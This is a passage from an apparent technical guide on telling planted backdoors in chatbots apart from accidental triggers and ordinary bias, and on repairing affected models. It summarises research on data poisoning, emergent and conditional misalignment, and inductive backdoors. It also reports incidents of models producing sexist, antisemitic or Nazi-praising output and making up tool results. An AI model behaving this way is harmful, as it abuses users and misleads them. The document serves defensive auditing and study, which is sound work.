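P(F) is the total probability of words such as "she" as the next token, and P(M) is the same for words such as "he". When the concept was merely nearby, the average shift towards the stereotyped gender was 0.66, so the odds of that gender nearly doubled (e^0.66 ≈ 1.9). Some of the shift towards women may come from the wording of the matched prompts, because neutral concepts such as a coffee shop also moved these models towards female words, by 0.11 to 0.23. But female-associated concepts moved them by 0.81 to 1.02, so the wording doesn't explain most of the effect.

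An evaluator who treated the female-associated concepts as a trigger and a female answer as the target behaviour would report an attack success rate of 34.8% and an accidental trigger rate of 14.2%, even though nobody is known to have planted a trigger. The gap between the two rates is four times the one in the equal-pay example. The behaviour measured here is a guess about somebody's gender, not an insult.

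Older chatbots also gave toxic replies more often to some kinds of comments than to others. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sent comments from 4chan's politics board and four Reddit forums to two public chatbots, and scored both the comments and the replies with Perspective API. The smaller chatbot gave toxic replies to about 7.3% of the non-toxic 4chan comments, compared with 0.5% of those from Reddit's film forum. These replies to non-toxic 4chan comments made up 5.21% of all its exchanges using 4chan comments. (The paper's text calls this a share of the toxic replies, but its table shows that it is a share of all exchanges.) The 4chan comments that drew these replies were often about race, gender or politics, and many were questions.

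Perspective may have missed hostility in some of these "non-toxic" comments. But Si and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on them to write new non-toxic messages, and 8.27% of its messages drew a toxic reply from DialoGPT, a chatbot that hadn't been used to collect the comments. An outsider can therefore find inputs that work rather like triggers in a model that nobody has poisoned.

### Triggers that nobody meant to plant

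Models can also acquire narrow triggers by accident, and these look much more like backdoors. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains one way this happens. Developers assemble the later stages of training from separate datasets, each meant to teach one skill, and the model may learn to respond to an incidental feature of a dataset.

One of Murray and colleagues' examples is Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all of its training data. About 250 of the training examples ask when someone invented something he didn't invent, and the recorded reply corrects the mistake. The model learned to deny true facts too when users asked about them in the same form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't. Murray and colleagues found similar faults in commercial models. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a user that "5+8=13"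 was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it then praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that such training erodes the model's earlier safety training. If that is right, sexist remarks from such a model may well be ordinary bias from pre-training that safety training had suppressed.

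Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that this harmful behaviour can appear mainly when a trigger is present. They trained GPT-4.1 on examples of insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes, such as teaching a security class. The models gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers added a note that the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of answers were harmful, averaged over eight questions and seven trained models.

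One printed example concerns gender roles. When the user simply asks what the model thinks about women and men, it replies that people vary widely within each group. With the classroom note added, it replies that women belong in the kitchen. The model had learned to give a sexist reply in response to a trigger, although its training examples were all requests for code. (GPT-4o trained on the same data gave harmful answers only 0.3% of the time, so the effect depends on the model.)

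A topic can become a trigger in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were harmful, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The researchers had planted dangerous recipes, but not dangerous advice for bored people on fishing trips.

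The training data may contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper on "inductive backdoors", in which a model works out both from what it already knows. The researchers trained a model to pursue the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator from the first. An attacker could use this effect, so harmless-looking data doesn't rule out an attack.

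### Checking the instructions and the code

Before examining how a model was trained, an auditor should check whether something outside the model is causing the offensive output. Most chatbots receive standing instructions from their operator, called a system prompt, along with each message. Changing these instructions can suddenly alter the chatbot's behaviour without changing the model's weights.

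In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants*, it did so even in conversations that had little or nothing to do with the subject. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. If so, a person planted the behaviour in instructions that the company could read and correct.

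In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July to code that fed into Grok restored old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one component at a time. It blamed three instructions: not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread.

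xAI's account fits the timing of the outburst on 8 July, but it doesn't cover everything that Grok posted that month. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes a reply from the weekend before, in which Grok repeated an antisemitic myth about Hollywood, although it had criticised such myths in the past. The update of 7 July came too late to have caused that reply. xAI had publicly changed other instructions that weekend, and MS NOW notes that it may have made further changes in private. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the ablations on the system as it had been on 8 July.

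The explanation also doesn't show that Grok's weights played no part. Dubiński and colleagues used two of the three lines as a system prompt for GPT-4.1, and the original model did not become harmful. Some versions they had trained on insecure code did, and this prompt produced an especially high rate of harmful answers. An instruction that is harmless with one model can therefore act as a trigger with another. However, their test questions didn't include extremist posts for the model to imitate, so the original model's good behaviour doesn't prove that Grok's weights were at fault.

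An operator can tell whether new instructions or new weights caused the insults by testing all four combinations of old and new instructions and weights. If the new instructions produce insults with both sets of weights, the instructions are enough to explain them. If they do so only with the new weights, the operator needs to investigate the model as well. The operator should also check any text that users can insert. In 2026, Grok posted offensive claims about Elon Musk after users wrote them in their profiles and asked it to read the profiles out. Tay had similarly repeated whatever users told it to.

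An outside auditor usually can't change a commercial chatbot's instructions, so they can attribute the behaviour only to the chatbot as a whole, not to its weights.

### Near-miss prompts

If the behaviour persists with plain instructions, the cause is probably in the weights. Five kinds of evidence can help show whether somebody planted it. Ordered from the weakest and easiest to obtain to the strongest and hardest, they are near-miss prompts, a matched control model, training checkpoints, the training data, and evidence about a person.

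In the equal-pay example, near-miss prompts would include questions about pay in general, men's pay and maternity leave. If the model produces abuse only when asked about equal pay, that rules out indiscriminate poisoning, which would make it abuse everybody, and broader kinds of ordinary bias, which would make it abusive at any mention of women.

A sharp boundary in a near-miss test doesn't rule out a narrow accident. Tülu 3 wrongly denies facts when the question takes a particular form, and that trigger would look quite specific in such a test. A planted trigger can also fail the test, as the Biden trigger in *ToxScreen* did by responding to other politicians' names. A sharp boundary therefore raises suspicion of a planted trigger, but a blurred one is only weak evidence against it.

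Sometimes an auditor can't run these prompts, perhaps because the operator has withdrawn the chatbot and only a few complaints remain. The auditor then can't rule out any of the causes above, including a general hostility unrelated to equal pay.

### A matched control model

A matched control model shows how much of the effect would have appeared anyway. Suppose the auditor sends the same 600 questions to the suspect model and to a control, with these results:

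| | Toxic replies, equal pay | Toxic replies, other workplace questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 21 of 300 (7.0%) | 6 of 300 (2.0%) | 5.0 points |
| Control model | 14 of 300 (4.7%) | 5 of 300 (1.7%) | 3.0 points |

The control is also more toxic about equal pay, so ordinary bias could explain 3.0 of the 5.0 points. The excess is

(7.0 − 2.0) − (4.7 − 1.7) = 2.0 points

The standard errors of the two differences are 1.68 and 1.42 points. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the excess is

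√(1.68² + 1.42²) ≈ 2.20 points

and the 95% interval runs from about −2.3 to 6.3 points. The test therefore hasn't shown that anybody planted anything. It hasn't cleared the model either, since an excess of 6 points would also be compatible with the data. Without the control, the auditor would have had a gap of 5.0 points with an interval well clear of zero, and could easily have mistaken it for a backdoor.

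Because both models answered the same questions, a paired analysis can narrow the interval. Suppose both models gave toxic replies to 10 of the equal-pay questions and 3 of the others. The interval then narrows to about −0.9 to 4.9 points, which still includes zero. Without pairing, the auditor would need about 2,850 questions in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of 2.0 points.

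Two models trained the same way can behave differently by chance, so asking more questions can't make up for having only one control. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds, and tested them with an instruction to be funny when role-playing. Some never identified themselves as Hitler, and others did so up to 90% of the time. An auditor with enough resources should train several controls and check whether the suspect model falls outside their range.

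#### What a control leaves open

A clear excess over several controls would rule out the original model, the shared data and the training method as explanations. The cause would have to be in the examples that the controls didn't receive, but those could still have produced the trigger by accident. Dubiński and colleagues' control models, trained on secure code, gave almost no harmful answers with or without the classroom note, so this comparison would have made the study's accidental trigger look planted.

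Researchers who plant a backdoor know which examples to leave out when they train a control model. *ToxScreen* reports that the planted trigger stood out in several models trained to label harmful messages as safe, while no string stood out as much in the matched controls. An auditor doesn't know which examples are poisoned and may have to train a separate control for each suspicious data source, leaving that source out.

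If the auditor cannot train a control, they can ask the same questions of other models from the same family. If offensive or sexist output rises equally in all of them, the cause is likely to be ordinary bias from shared pre-training data. A rise in the suspect model alone could come from any difference in how the models were made, so it justifies further investigation but is not enough to accuse anyone of planting a trigger.

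### Training checkpoints

Developers usually save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. If the excess is near zero in the February and March checkpoints but five points in the April one, the auditor can start by examining the data or procedure changes introduced between March and April.

Murray and colleagues used checkpoints in this way to study Tülu 3's tendency to call a maths program it had no access to and make up the results. Adding LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, to a question made this behaviour 50% more common in the finished model and lowered the model's accuracy. The researchers compared checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on maths problems. The behaviour was already present at the supervised stage and persisted through the other two, even though the reinforcement learning rewarded correct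 answers. The later stages therefore can't have introduced the cause.

A sudden change between two checkpoints rules out bias that built up slowly throughout training. However, a behaviour can appear at a later stage of training than its cause. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poison was in the pre-training data, but the largest model rarely produced the malicious command until fine-tuning taught it to follow instructions. An auditor who looked only at the fine-tuning data would have wrongly blamed the people who supplied it.

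If the developer has deleted the checkpoints, earlier public releases of the same model are a rough substitute. Comparing releases narrows the search much less, because the interval between them may cover months of work by many people.

### The training data

If the auditor has the data, they can look for examples that pair the suspected trigger with the target behaviour. This is easy when the trigger is an odd string. For a topic, Murray and colleagues built a tool that works backwards from the model's bad reply:

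1. A language model describes the features of the reply and selects those most responsible for the fault.
2. The tool finds the 1,000 most similar features among replies in the training data.
3. It counts which features the prompts for those replies have in common.
4. It reports the most frequent feature that also occurs in the prompt under investigation.

In Tülu 3, this tool traced unwanted code to prompts with formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset. For the hardware shop, an auditor would start from an insulting reply and check whether similar replies in the data tend to follow questions about equal pay.

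Such a pattern is only a correlation, so the next step is to retrain the model without those examples. Murray and colleagues did this for the inventor questions by training models with different numbers of examples that deny false facts. Removing those examples reduced the wrong denials, and so did adding examples that confirm true facts. If the insults about equal pay disappear when the auditor retrains the model without 400 dialogues, those dialogues are very probably the cause.

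Finding a trigger in a text generator would still leave it unclear whether anybody had added it on purpose. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a planted trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about one or the other. Its evidence comes from image classifiers. The researchers pasted hats onto some training photographs of cats without changing the labels, and the model became more likely to call any animal in a hat a cat. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make an ordinary model classify the whole picture as a tennis ball, even though nobody had planted that trigger.

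Khaddaj and colleagues propose the assumption that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when k training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the effect of adding one more such example. A red square that always goes with the wrong label has a large effect from the first few examples. To demonstrate this, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a set of small images.

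The detection method uses an approximation that needs less compute, but the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature probably fails for equal pay. The web already contains many arguments about equal pay, including hostile ones, so each poisoned example would add little. A rare brand name such as Corvane would be much more likely to be the strongest feature.

Clean-looking training data doesn't rule out a planted trigger. The trigger could be inductive, a builder could have deleted the poisoned examples after training, or someone could have edited the weights directly, as the Lazarus method does. If the data is unavailable, an auditor with the weights can try to make the model repeat some of it, as Microsoft's scanner does. Finding poisoned examples this way would be strong evidence of a planted trigger, but failing to find any would be only weak evidence against one.

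### Evidence about a person

A trigger was planted only if someone intended it, and only evidence of what people did or wrote can settle that. An auditor might find a contractor's upload of 400 insulting dialogues that no one had asked for, a message discussing the trigger, or a script that attached the insults to questions about equal pay. Such a script would make an accident extremely unlikely.

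Access records alone are weaker evidence because they identify an account, which someone else could have been using. Even if the contractor uploaded the file, they might have copied the dialogues from a forum without reading them. An auditor should check whether the dialogues follow a template, whether they arrived together, and whether the same contractor's other work contains anything similar.

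Without evidence of this kind, an auditor can responsibly report only trigger-like behaviour, whether or not its technical cause is known. That is enough for most operators to justify withdrawing the model, but it isn't grounds for accusing anyone of sabotage.

### Why most flagged models may be innocent

A test that makes few mistakes can still be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose a company screens 1,000 models, of which 5 have planted triggers. The test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the others. On average, the results would be:

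| | Planted trigger | No planted trigger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 29.85 | 34.35 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 965.15 | 965.65 |

Only 4.5 of about 34 flagged models, or 13%, have a planted trigger. False alarms outnumber real cases because far more models lack a planted trigger than have one.

It is sometimes easier to do the same calculation with odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

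Here, that is (5/995) × (0.90/0.03), or about 0.15 to 1. The test result multiplies the odds of planting by 30, but those odds were very low to begin with.

Nobody knows what share of models have planted triggers, and the 5 in 1,000 is invented. If the share were 1 in 10,000, only about 0.3% of flagged models would have one. If it were 1 in 10, as it might be among models from a source that had already distributed poisoned ones, 77% of flagged models would. The false alarm rate is often uncertain too. An auditor would have to test about 100 clean models without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 3%, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had only 13 clean models in their main experiment.

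A second test can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, 82% of the models that fail both will have a planted trigger. But a model with ordinary bias about equal pay will keep failing tests that count its toxic replies to questions on that topic, so the second test should use a different kind of evidence, such as a control model or the training data.

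### Can behaviour alone reveal a builder's intent?

A builder who plants a bias, like the attacker Das and colleagues imagine, controls the records and can withhold everything except the chatbot. Without those records, it might be impossible to tell a planted topic trigger from ordinary bias.

A model's replies and weights cannot prove that someone biased it on purpose. Suppose a company trains a model on one-sided articles about equal pay because its owner enjoys seeing women ridiculed. A second company trains the same original model on the same articles, with the same settings and random seed, because none of its staff has read them. The two models have identical weights and respond identically to every prompt, so neither testing their replies nor examining their weights can show which owner was malicious.

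*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) formally defines a backdoor that tests of behaviour can't detect. Roughly, no efficient program that can only send queries to a model can tell whether the model was trained by the attacker or trained honestly. The definition depends on what counts as honest training. The first company's bias is undetectable if honest training includes carelessly using one-sided articles. If honest training means using a balanced collection, an auditor with enough questions might well notice the difference, but would catch the careless company too.

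An auditor can learn something from behaviour without proof, because some patterns are much less likely than others to arise by accident. Suppose a chatbot insults women only when they mention one of Corvane's competitors, and ten other models trained on similar web data don't do this. A model is unlikely to learn that rule from ordinary text, but somebody who wanted to hurt the competitor might plant it. If the pattern were 50 times as likely with planting as without it, the odds of planting in the example above would rise from 5:995 to about 1:4, a probability of 20%. Learning that Corvane had paid for the model would raise the probability much further, but that isn't evidence from behaviour.

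This reply is convincing for odd triggers that serve somebody's interests, although the unintended triggers in Tülu 3 and GPT-4.1 show that accidents can be odd too. It is much less convincing for equal pay. Hostility on that subject is common in human writing, and other models are likely to share some of it. A builder who wanted more could add a moderate amount without a sharp boundary around the topic, and observing the model's behaviour alone would then barely change the odds that the trigger was planted.

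An operator can decide whether to keep using the chatbot without knowing what the builder intended, because the replies do the same harm to users either way. Deciding whether to accept another model from the same builder is harder, and the operator would need the training data, the checkpoints and a record of who changed them.

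## Blocking triggered inputs and repairing the model

An operator whose chatbot insults some of its customers should usually replace it with an earlier version that doesn't. If no such version exists, the operator can act on the training data, incoming messages, replies before anyone reads them, or the model's weights. A company that only rents access to somebody else's model can act only on the messages and replies.

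### Cleaning the training data

The simplest precaution is to delete any training data that a toxicity classifier flags. Cheruvu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on conversations they had poisoned, either with openly offensive replies or with subtler ones, such as biased opinions and agreement with toxic messages. Deleting the flagged examples removed less than half of the resulting harm, because the model still learned from the examples the classifier had missed.

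Their own defence, Optimus, replaces the flagged replies:

1. The Llama 2 judge described earlier flags toxic conversations.
2. A language model writes a kind, relevant reply in place of each flagged one.
3. The operator fine-tunes the chatbot on the corrected data.
4. Preference training then rewards the chatbot for favouring each new reply over the toxic one it replaced.

The table gives the share of harmful replies to toxic prompts:

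| Training | Openly offensive poison | Subtler poison |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Poison, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Flagged examples deleted | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Flagged replies replaced (steps 1 to 3) | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| All four steps | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Replacing probably works better than deleting because the chatbot then trains on many hostile prompts followed by civil replies, which counteract the toxic examples that remain. The full method can work even with a poor judge, depending on what the judge misses. When the researchers made the judge miss 85% of the biased opinions, 13.6% of the chatbot's replies were harmful, about the same as without any poison. When it missed 85% of the replies that agreed with toxic messages, the most common kind in that dataset, 46% of the chatbot's replies were harmful.

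These experiments concern indiscriminate poisoning. To test a backdoor, Cheruvu and colleagues repeated the attack by Weeks and colleagues on the small chatbot DD-BART, using abuse designed to get past filters. Without a defence, 62.2% of triggered replies were toxic. The filters from the original study reduced this to 15.6%, and Optimus reduced it to 0.04%. Optimus did very well, but this test covered only one small model and abuse that a good judge can recognise. If the judge missed politely worded sexism, those replies would stay in the training data with the trigger still attached.

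Optimus increased the fine-tuning time from 1.2 to 2.5 hours on two graphics processors, not counting the time to write the replacements. It also assumes the starting model is clean, so it isn't designed to remove a backdoor from a downloaded model.

### Checking messages as they arrive

Sun and colleagues propose two tests for a finished chatbot. The simpler one relies on the idea that if a small change to a message completely changes the reply, the change may have removed a trigger. The operator deletes one word at a time, generates a new reply each time, and compares it with the original reply using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning:

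score(x) = the largest value of 1 − similarity(y, yᵢ)

y is the reply to the message x, and yᵢ is the reply after deleting the i-th word. The paper's formula leaves out the "1 −", so it would make identical replies look the most suspicious. A 12-word message requires 13 replies. For triggers that don't depend on a single word, the operator paraphrases the whole message instead.

This test works well in translation, where a sentence has one correct meaning. On the smaller translation dataset, word deletion caught 97% of inserted trigger words with 2% false alarms. In dialogue it caught 96%, but false alarms rose to 21% because one question can have many good answers. When Sun and colleagues asked their chatbot "what 's your name?", it answered "David", but it answered "John" to "what is your name?". The test counts the different names as a large change in meaning, so it flags a harmless question.

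#### Working backwards from the reply

The other test asks how probable the message is, given the reply. "David" and "John" are different answers, but both suggest that somebody asked for a name. An insult about women gives little reason to expect a question about returning a drill. To measure this, the operator trains a separate model on clean conversations with the two sides swapped, so that it predicts the message from the reply. The score is

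score(x) = |log p(x | y) − log p(x′ | y′)| / |x|

where x′ is the altered message, y′ is the reply to it, and |x| is the length of the original message in tokens.

Suppose a customer asks, "Can I return the Corvane drill?", which we can count as six tokens. The backdoored chatbot replies with an insult, and log p(x | y) is −42. Without the word "Corvane", it explains the returns policy, and log p(x′ | y′) is −15. The score is 27/6, or 4.5. For the question about the chatbot's name, the two values might be −6.0 and −6.4 over four tokens, giving a score of 0.1. A threshold of 1 would separate the two cases. (All these probabilities are invented.)

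Part of the 4.5 may come from the word's rarity rather than the insult, though. A rare word is hard to predict from any reply, so deleting it makes the message more probable even if both replies are polite. If rarity accounts for 12 of the 27 units, a clean chatbot would score 2.0 on the same message and cross the threshold. The trigger words in the experiment were rare strings, which may have made them easier to catch.

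The dialogue results give the share of triggered messages caught, then the share of clean messages wrongly flagged. ONION, an older method, checks the input for words that make it improbable and does not examine the reply.

| Trigger | Change in reply, word deleted | Change in reply, paraphrase | ONION | Message given reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 96% / 21% | 93% / 18% | 94% / 3% | 97% / 2% |
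| Sentence structure | 61% / 34% | 83% / 15% | 58% / 35% | 3% / 4% |
| Choice of synonyms | 68% / 34% | 80% / 25% | 61% / 41% | 93% / 5% |
| No added trigger | 52% / 45% | 69% / 28% | 51% / 47% | 86% / 17% |

The 3% figure for sentence-structure triggers is almost certainly a misprint. The attacked chatbot's BLEU score on these triggered messages was 3.94 without a defence and 0.44 with this one. A defence that caught only 3% of the triggers would have left the score almost unchanged. ONION caught 58% of them, and the score with it was 2.79.

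ONION works nearly as well as the backward test against inserted trigger words, and it doesn't need a second dialogue model. The backward test is most useful against less conspicuous triggers, but in the hardest case it wrongly flags about one ordinary message in six.

#### What to do with a flagged message

If one message in 10,000 contains the trigger, even a 2% false alarm rate means about 200 wrongly flagged messages for each real one, so refusing to answer every flagged message would annoy far more customers than it protected. Sun and colleagues instead modify the flagged message and generate a new reply. Deleting a stray string does little harm, but deleting "not" from a customer's complaint could reverse its meaning.

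An operator can also paraphrase every message without checking it for a trigger. In the same experiments, translating each message into German and back reduced the BLEU score on messages with an inserted trigger from 4.13 to 0.59, while the score on clean messages stayed about the same. When the trigger was a choice of synonyms instead, the clean score fell from 1.42 to 0.85.

None of these input tests is likely to stop a topic trigger such as equal pay, because the altered message is still about the same topic. The chatbot gives a hostile answer to both versions, so the score stays low. The backward test has a further weakness, because a sexist answer about equal pay still fits the question. Paraphrasing a message into standard English could disable a dialect trigger, but only if it removes the features that the model learned to recognise.

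### Filtering replies

An output filter scores each reply and blocks it, or requests another, if the score is too high. It works the same way whether a slur comes from a planted trigger or from ordinary bias, so it is useful while the operator is still investigating the cause.

How much the filter helps depends on the kind of abuse. Suppose the Corvane backdoor produces sexist replies to 90% of triggered messages. If the replies are open insults and the filter catches 95% of them, 4.5% of customers who send a triggered message still see one. If the replies are polite remarks about leaving the drilling to a husband, the filter may catch only about half, as Perspective API did with biased opinions. Then about 45% of these customers still get a sexist answer, and the operator may believe the problem is under control because the openly abusive replies have disappeared.

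A stricter filter could block good answers to questions about maternity leave or harassment, because scorers often flag harmless text about gender. Those who lose these answers will mostly be women, whom the backdoor may also have been meant to hurt. A filter also can't correct unequal treatment that shows up only when paired prompts are compared.

The operator should store each blocked reply with the message that led to it, as far as users' privacy allows. If most of the blocked replies follow messages about one brand or subject, that brand or subject is a good candidate for the trigger.

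### Replacing suspect words and smoothing the weights

Das and colleagues tried two defences against the biased models described earlier. One of them, CleanGen, compares the probabilities that the suspect model and a reference model give each token as the text is generated. Where the suspect model's probability is disproportionately high, CleanGen uses the reference model's choice. For example, if the suspect model gives "women" a 40% chance of being the next word in a reply about a drill, and the reference model gives it 0.2%, CleanGen would probably replace the word.

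CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more consistently from one layer to the next. This is based on the observation that the activity changes fairly smoothly on clean inputs but fluctuates when a trigger is present. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger.

The table shows average negativity before and after each defence for models trained to be negative about Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion. The general knowledge score is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test. An unpoisoned model scores 0.13 for negativity and 0.46 for general knowledge.

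| Attack | Negativity, no defence | Negativity, CROW | Negativity, CleanGen | Knowledge, no defence | Knowledge, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Virtual prompt | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Preference training | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

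CROW failed against the virtual prompt, the strongest of the attacks, and in some conditions made the bias worse. The score rose from 0.45 to 0.67 for one model trained entirely on answers about Biden that began normally and then turned hostile. A topic trigger alone can't explain the failure, because CROW removed the bias that ordinary fine-tuning had planted with the same kind of trigger.

CROW also lowered the fine-tuned models' knowledge score from 0.43 to 0.32, where guessing among four options would give 0.25. The paper doesn't appear to include an unpoisoned model treated with CROW, so the loss may come from removing the backdoor, from CROW's extra training, or from both. The repair can also introduce the kind of output it is supposed to remove. Some models that their builders had trained to be positive became hostile after CROW. One model trained to praise abortion rights, for instance,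 rose from 0.15 to 0.36 in negativity.

CleanGen brought scores under every attack close to the unpoisoned score and barely affected general knowledge scores, which stayed between 0.44 and 0.47 for the negative models. (The paper lists averages of 0.24 for two of the attacks, but these don't match its individual scores.) The main drawback is that the operator has to run two models at once, which Das and colleagues say doubles the computing overhead.

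In this test, CleanGen used the best possible reference, the original model that the researchers had backdoored. An operator who has the clean original could use it instead of the suspect model, unless the suspect model has since learned something valuable. Das and colleagues didn't test whether a special skill, such as answering questions about a shop's products, would survive CleanGen's replacements. A reference model from the same family would also share much of the suspect model's ordinary bias, and CleanGen would not replace a sexist word that is likely under both models.

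### Training the backdoor away

If a search has found the trigger, the operator can train the model to ignore it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, do this by inserting the trigger into ordinary prompts and keeping the good answers. Training then minimises

loss = −Σ log p(y | x′)

where x′ is the prompt with the trigger and y is the normal answer. This is the attacker's method in reverse. The researchers prefer it to training the model not to produce the whole triggered reply, because that reply may contain a useful answer after the insult, and the model would unlearn both.

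They also have a method for an operator who has seen the insult but doesn't know the trigger. They put adjustable numbers, which don't correspond to any words, in front of the prompt and tune them until the model produces the insult. The tuned numbers act as a stand-in for the trigger. They then train the model to answer normally when the stand-in is present, and report that this also removes the effect of the real trigger.

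In their experiments, the target was always the sentence "You are stupid" at the start of the reply. If a backdoor produced a new sexist remark each time, the operator would have no single sentence to tune the stand-in towards. The stand-in might also reach the insult by another route, as gradient search did in *ToxScreen*, and leave the planted route intact.

#### Adding harmless backdoors

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a defence that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. Whoever trains the model adds four harmless backdoors to the data, each linking a meaningless string to a nonsensical reply. Together they make up 4% of the examples. This is meant to teach the model to treat all strange triggers similarly, so that removing the harmless backdoors also removes the attacker's.

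The removal stage uses 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check. It minimises the average of

−log p(y | x) − λ · log σ(p(y | x_d) / p(y_d | x_d))

The first term keeps the model answering ordinary prompts well. In the second, x_d is a prompt with a harmless trigger, y is the normal answer, and y_d is the nonsense. The function σ rises with the ratio inside it, so training makes the normal answer more likely relative to the nonsense. The weight of the second term, λ, is 0.1 here.

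Kim and Lee tested the method on generated text, including rude and aggressive answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. They poisoned 20% of the training examples and tried four triggers: a rare string, an inserted sentence, a sentence structure, and the writing style of GPT-4o. Without a defence, Llama 2 7B gave abusive answers to 84–96% of triggered prompts. Fine-tuning it on the 128 clean examples alone left the rate at 80% or more for three of the four triggers. Adding the harmless backdoors brought the rate below 1% for all four. Each rate comes from 218 prompts, so even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

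There is some direct evidence that the backdoors merge. For toxic replies, the attacker's triggers and the harmless ones changed the model's internal activity in partly overlapping ways. The overlap averaged about 25%, against at most about 0.1% for random directions. The defence also depends on its settings, such as the number of harmless backdoors. On a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model, the sentence-structure attack still worked 99% of the time with one harmless backdoor, but two or four stopped it completely. With six, the attacks worked between 39% and 97% of the time. The researchers think the model had then learned a general rule to respond specially to anything odd in a prompt.

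The method also makes the model somewhat less capable. Qwen3 8B followed 90% of ordinary instructions correctly after clean training, and between 77% and 81% after the attack and this defence against toxic replies. Much of that loss came from the attack. The model learned the harmless backdoors at the same time as the attacker's, so the experiment doesn't show that an operator could use them to repair a finished model.

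### Retesting after a repair

After repairing a model, the operator needs to rerun the full test for a known trigger with the same scorer and settings but new prompts. Any triggered messages used to train the repaired model can't be reused in the test. The attack success rate should fall to that of a matched control model, if there is one. A drop from 90% to the control's 1%, for example, suggests that the repair has removed the backdoor, and the remaining 1% is probably ordinary bias.

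The main experiments in these repair studies test the same trigger after the repair as before it. That leaves an important gap, because a backdoor often responds to fragments of its trigger or to related names, and a model can learn to ignore one exact string without losing the wider association. An operator who has repaired the Corvane chatbot might get these invented results:

| Message contains | Sexist replies before repair | Sexist replies after repair |
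|---|---|---|
| "Corvane" | 270 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| "Corvayne", a misspelling | 240 of 300 | 66 of 300 |
| "Corvane" in an earlier turn of the conversation | 255 of 300 | 12 of 300 |
| A rival brand | 3 of 300 | 2 of 300 |
| No brand | 3 of 300 | 3 of 300 |

The repair would have appeared successful if the operator had tested only the exact trigger, but the misspelling still produces sexist output 22% of the time. Besides the near misses described earlier, the operator should test the trigger with different capitalisation, in translation, and at different positions in the message. For a topic trigger, the operator should ask about the topic in new words and try related topics. Each form needs enough prompts of its own, since 300 prompts spread over ten forms would leave only 30 for each. If the operator adds the misspelling to the repair data, the next test needs misspellings that the model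 hasn't seen.

A chatbot that refuses every question about Corvane drills or women's pay would pass a test that only checks for insults. Kim and Lee therefore measure how often the model follows the instruction correctly when the trigger is present. With four harmless backdoors, the small Qwen model did so for 69% to 79% of triggered prompts, depending on the trigger. The operator should also repeat the tests of normal ability and send paired prompts about men and women, in case the repair has replaced open abuse with worse service.

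Later changes can undo a good result. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the planted behaviour became more frequent after fine-tuning, so the operator should retest after any further training or change to the system prompt.

If nobody has found the trigger, the operator cannot directly test whether the repair worked. A model that gave no insults in ordinary tests before the repair will probably give none afterwards, even if the backdoor is still there. The operator can still check the repair method by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the model, with a similar kind of trigger and varied sexist replies, and applying the same repair to the copy. If the planted backdoor survives, the operator has no reason to trust the repair. Its removal would be modest evidence that the repair works, since the attacker's backdoor may be harder to remove.
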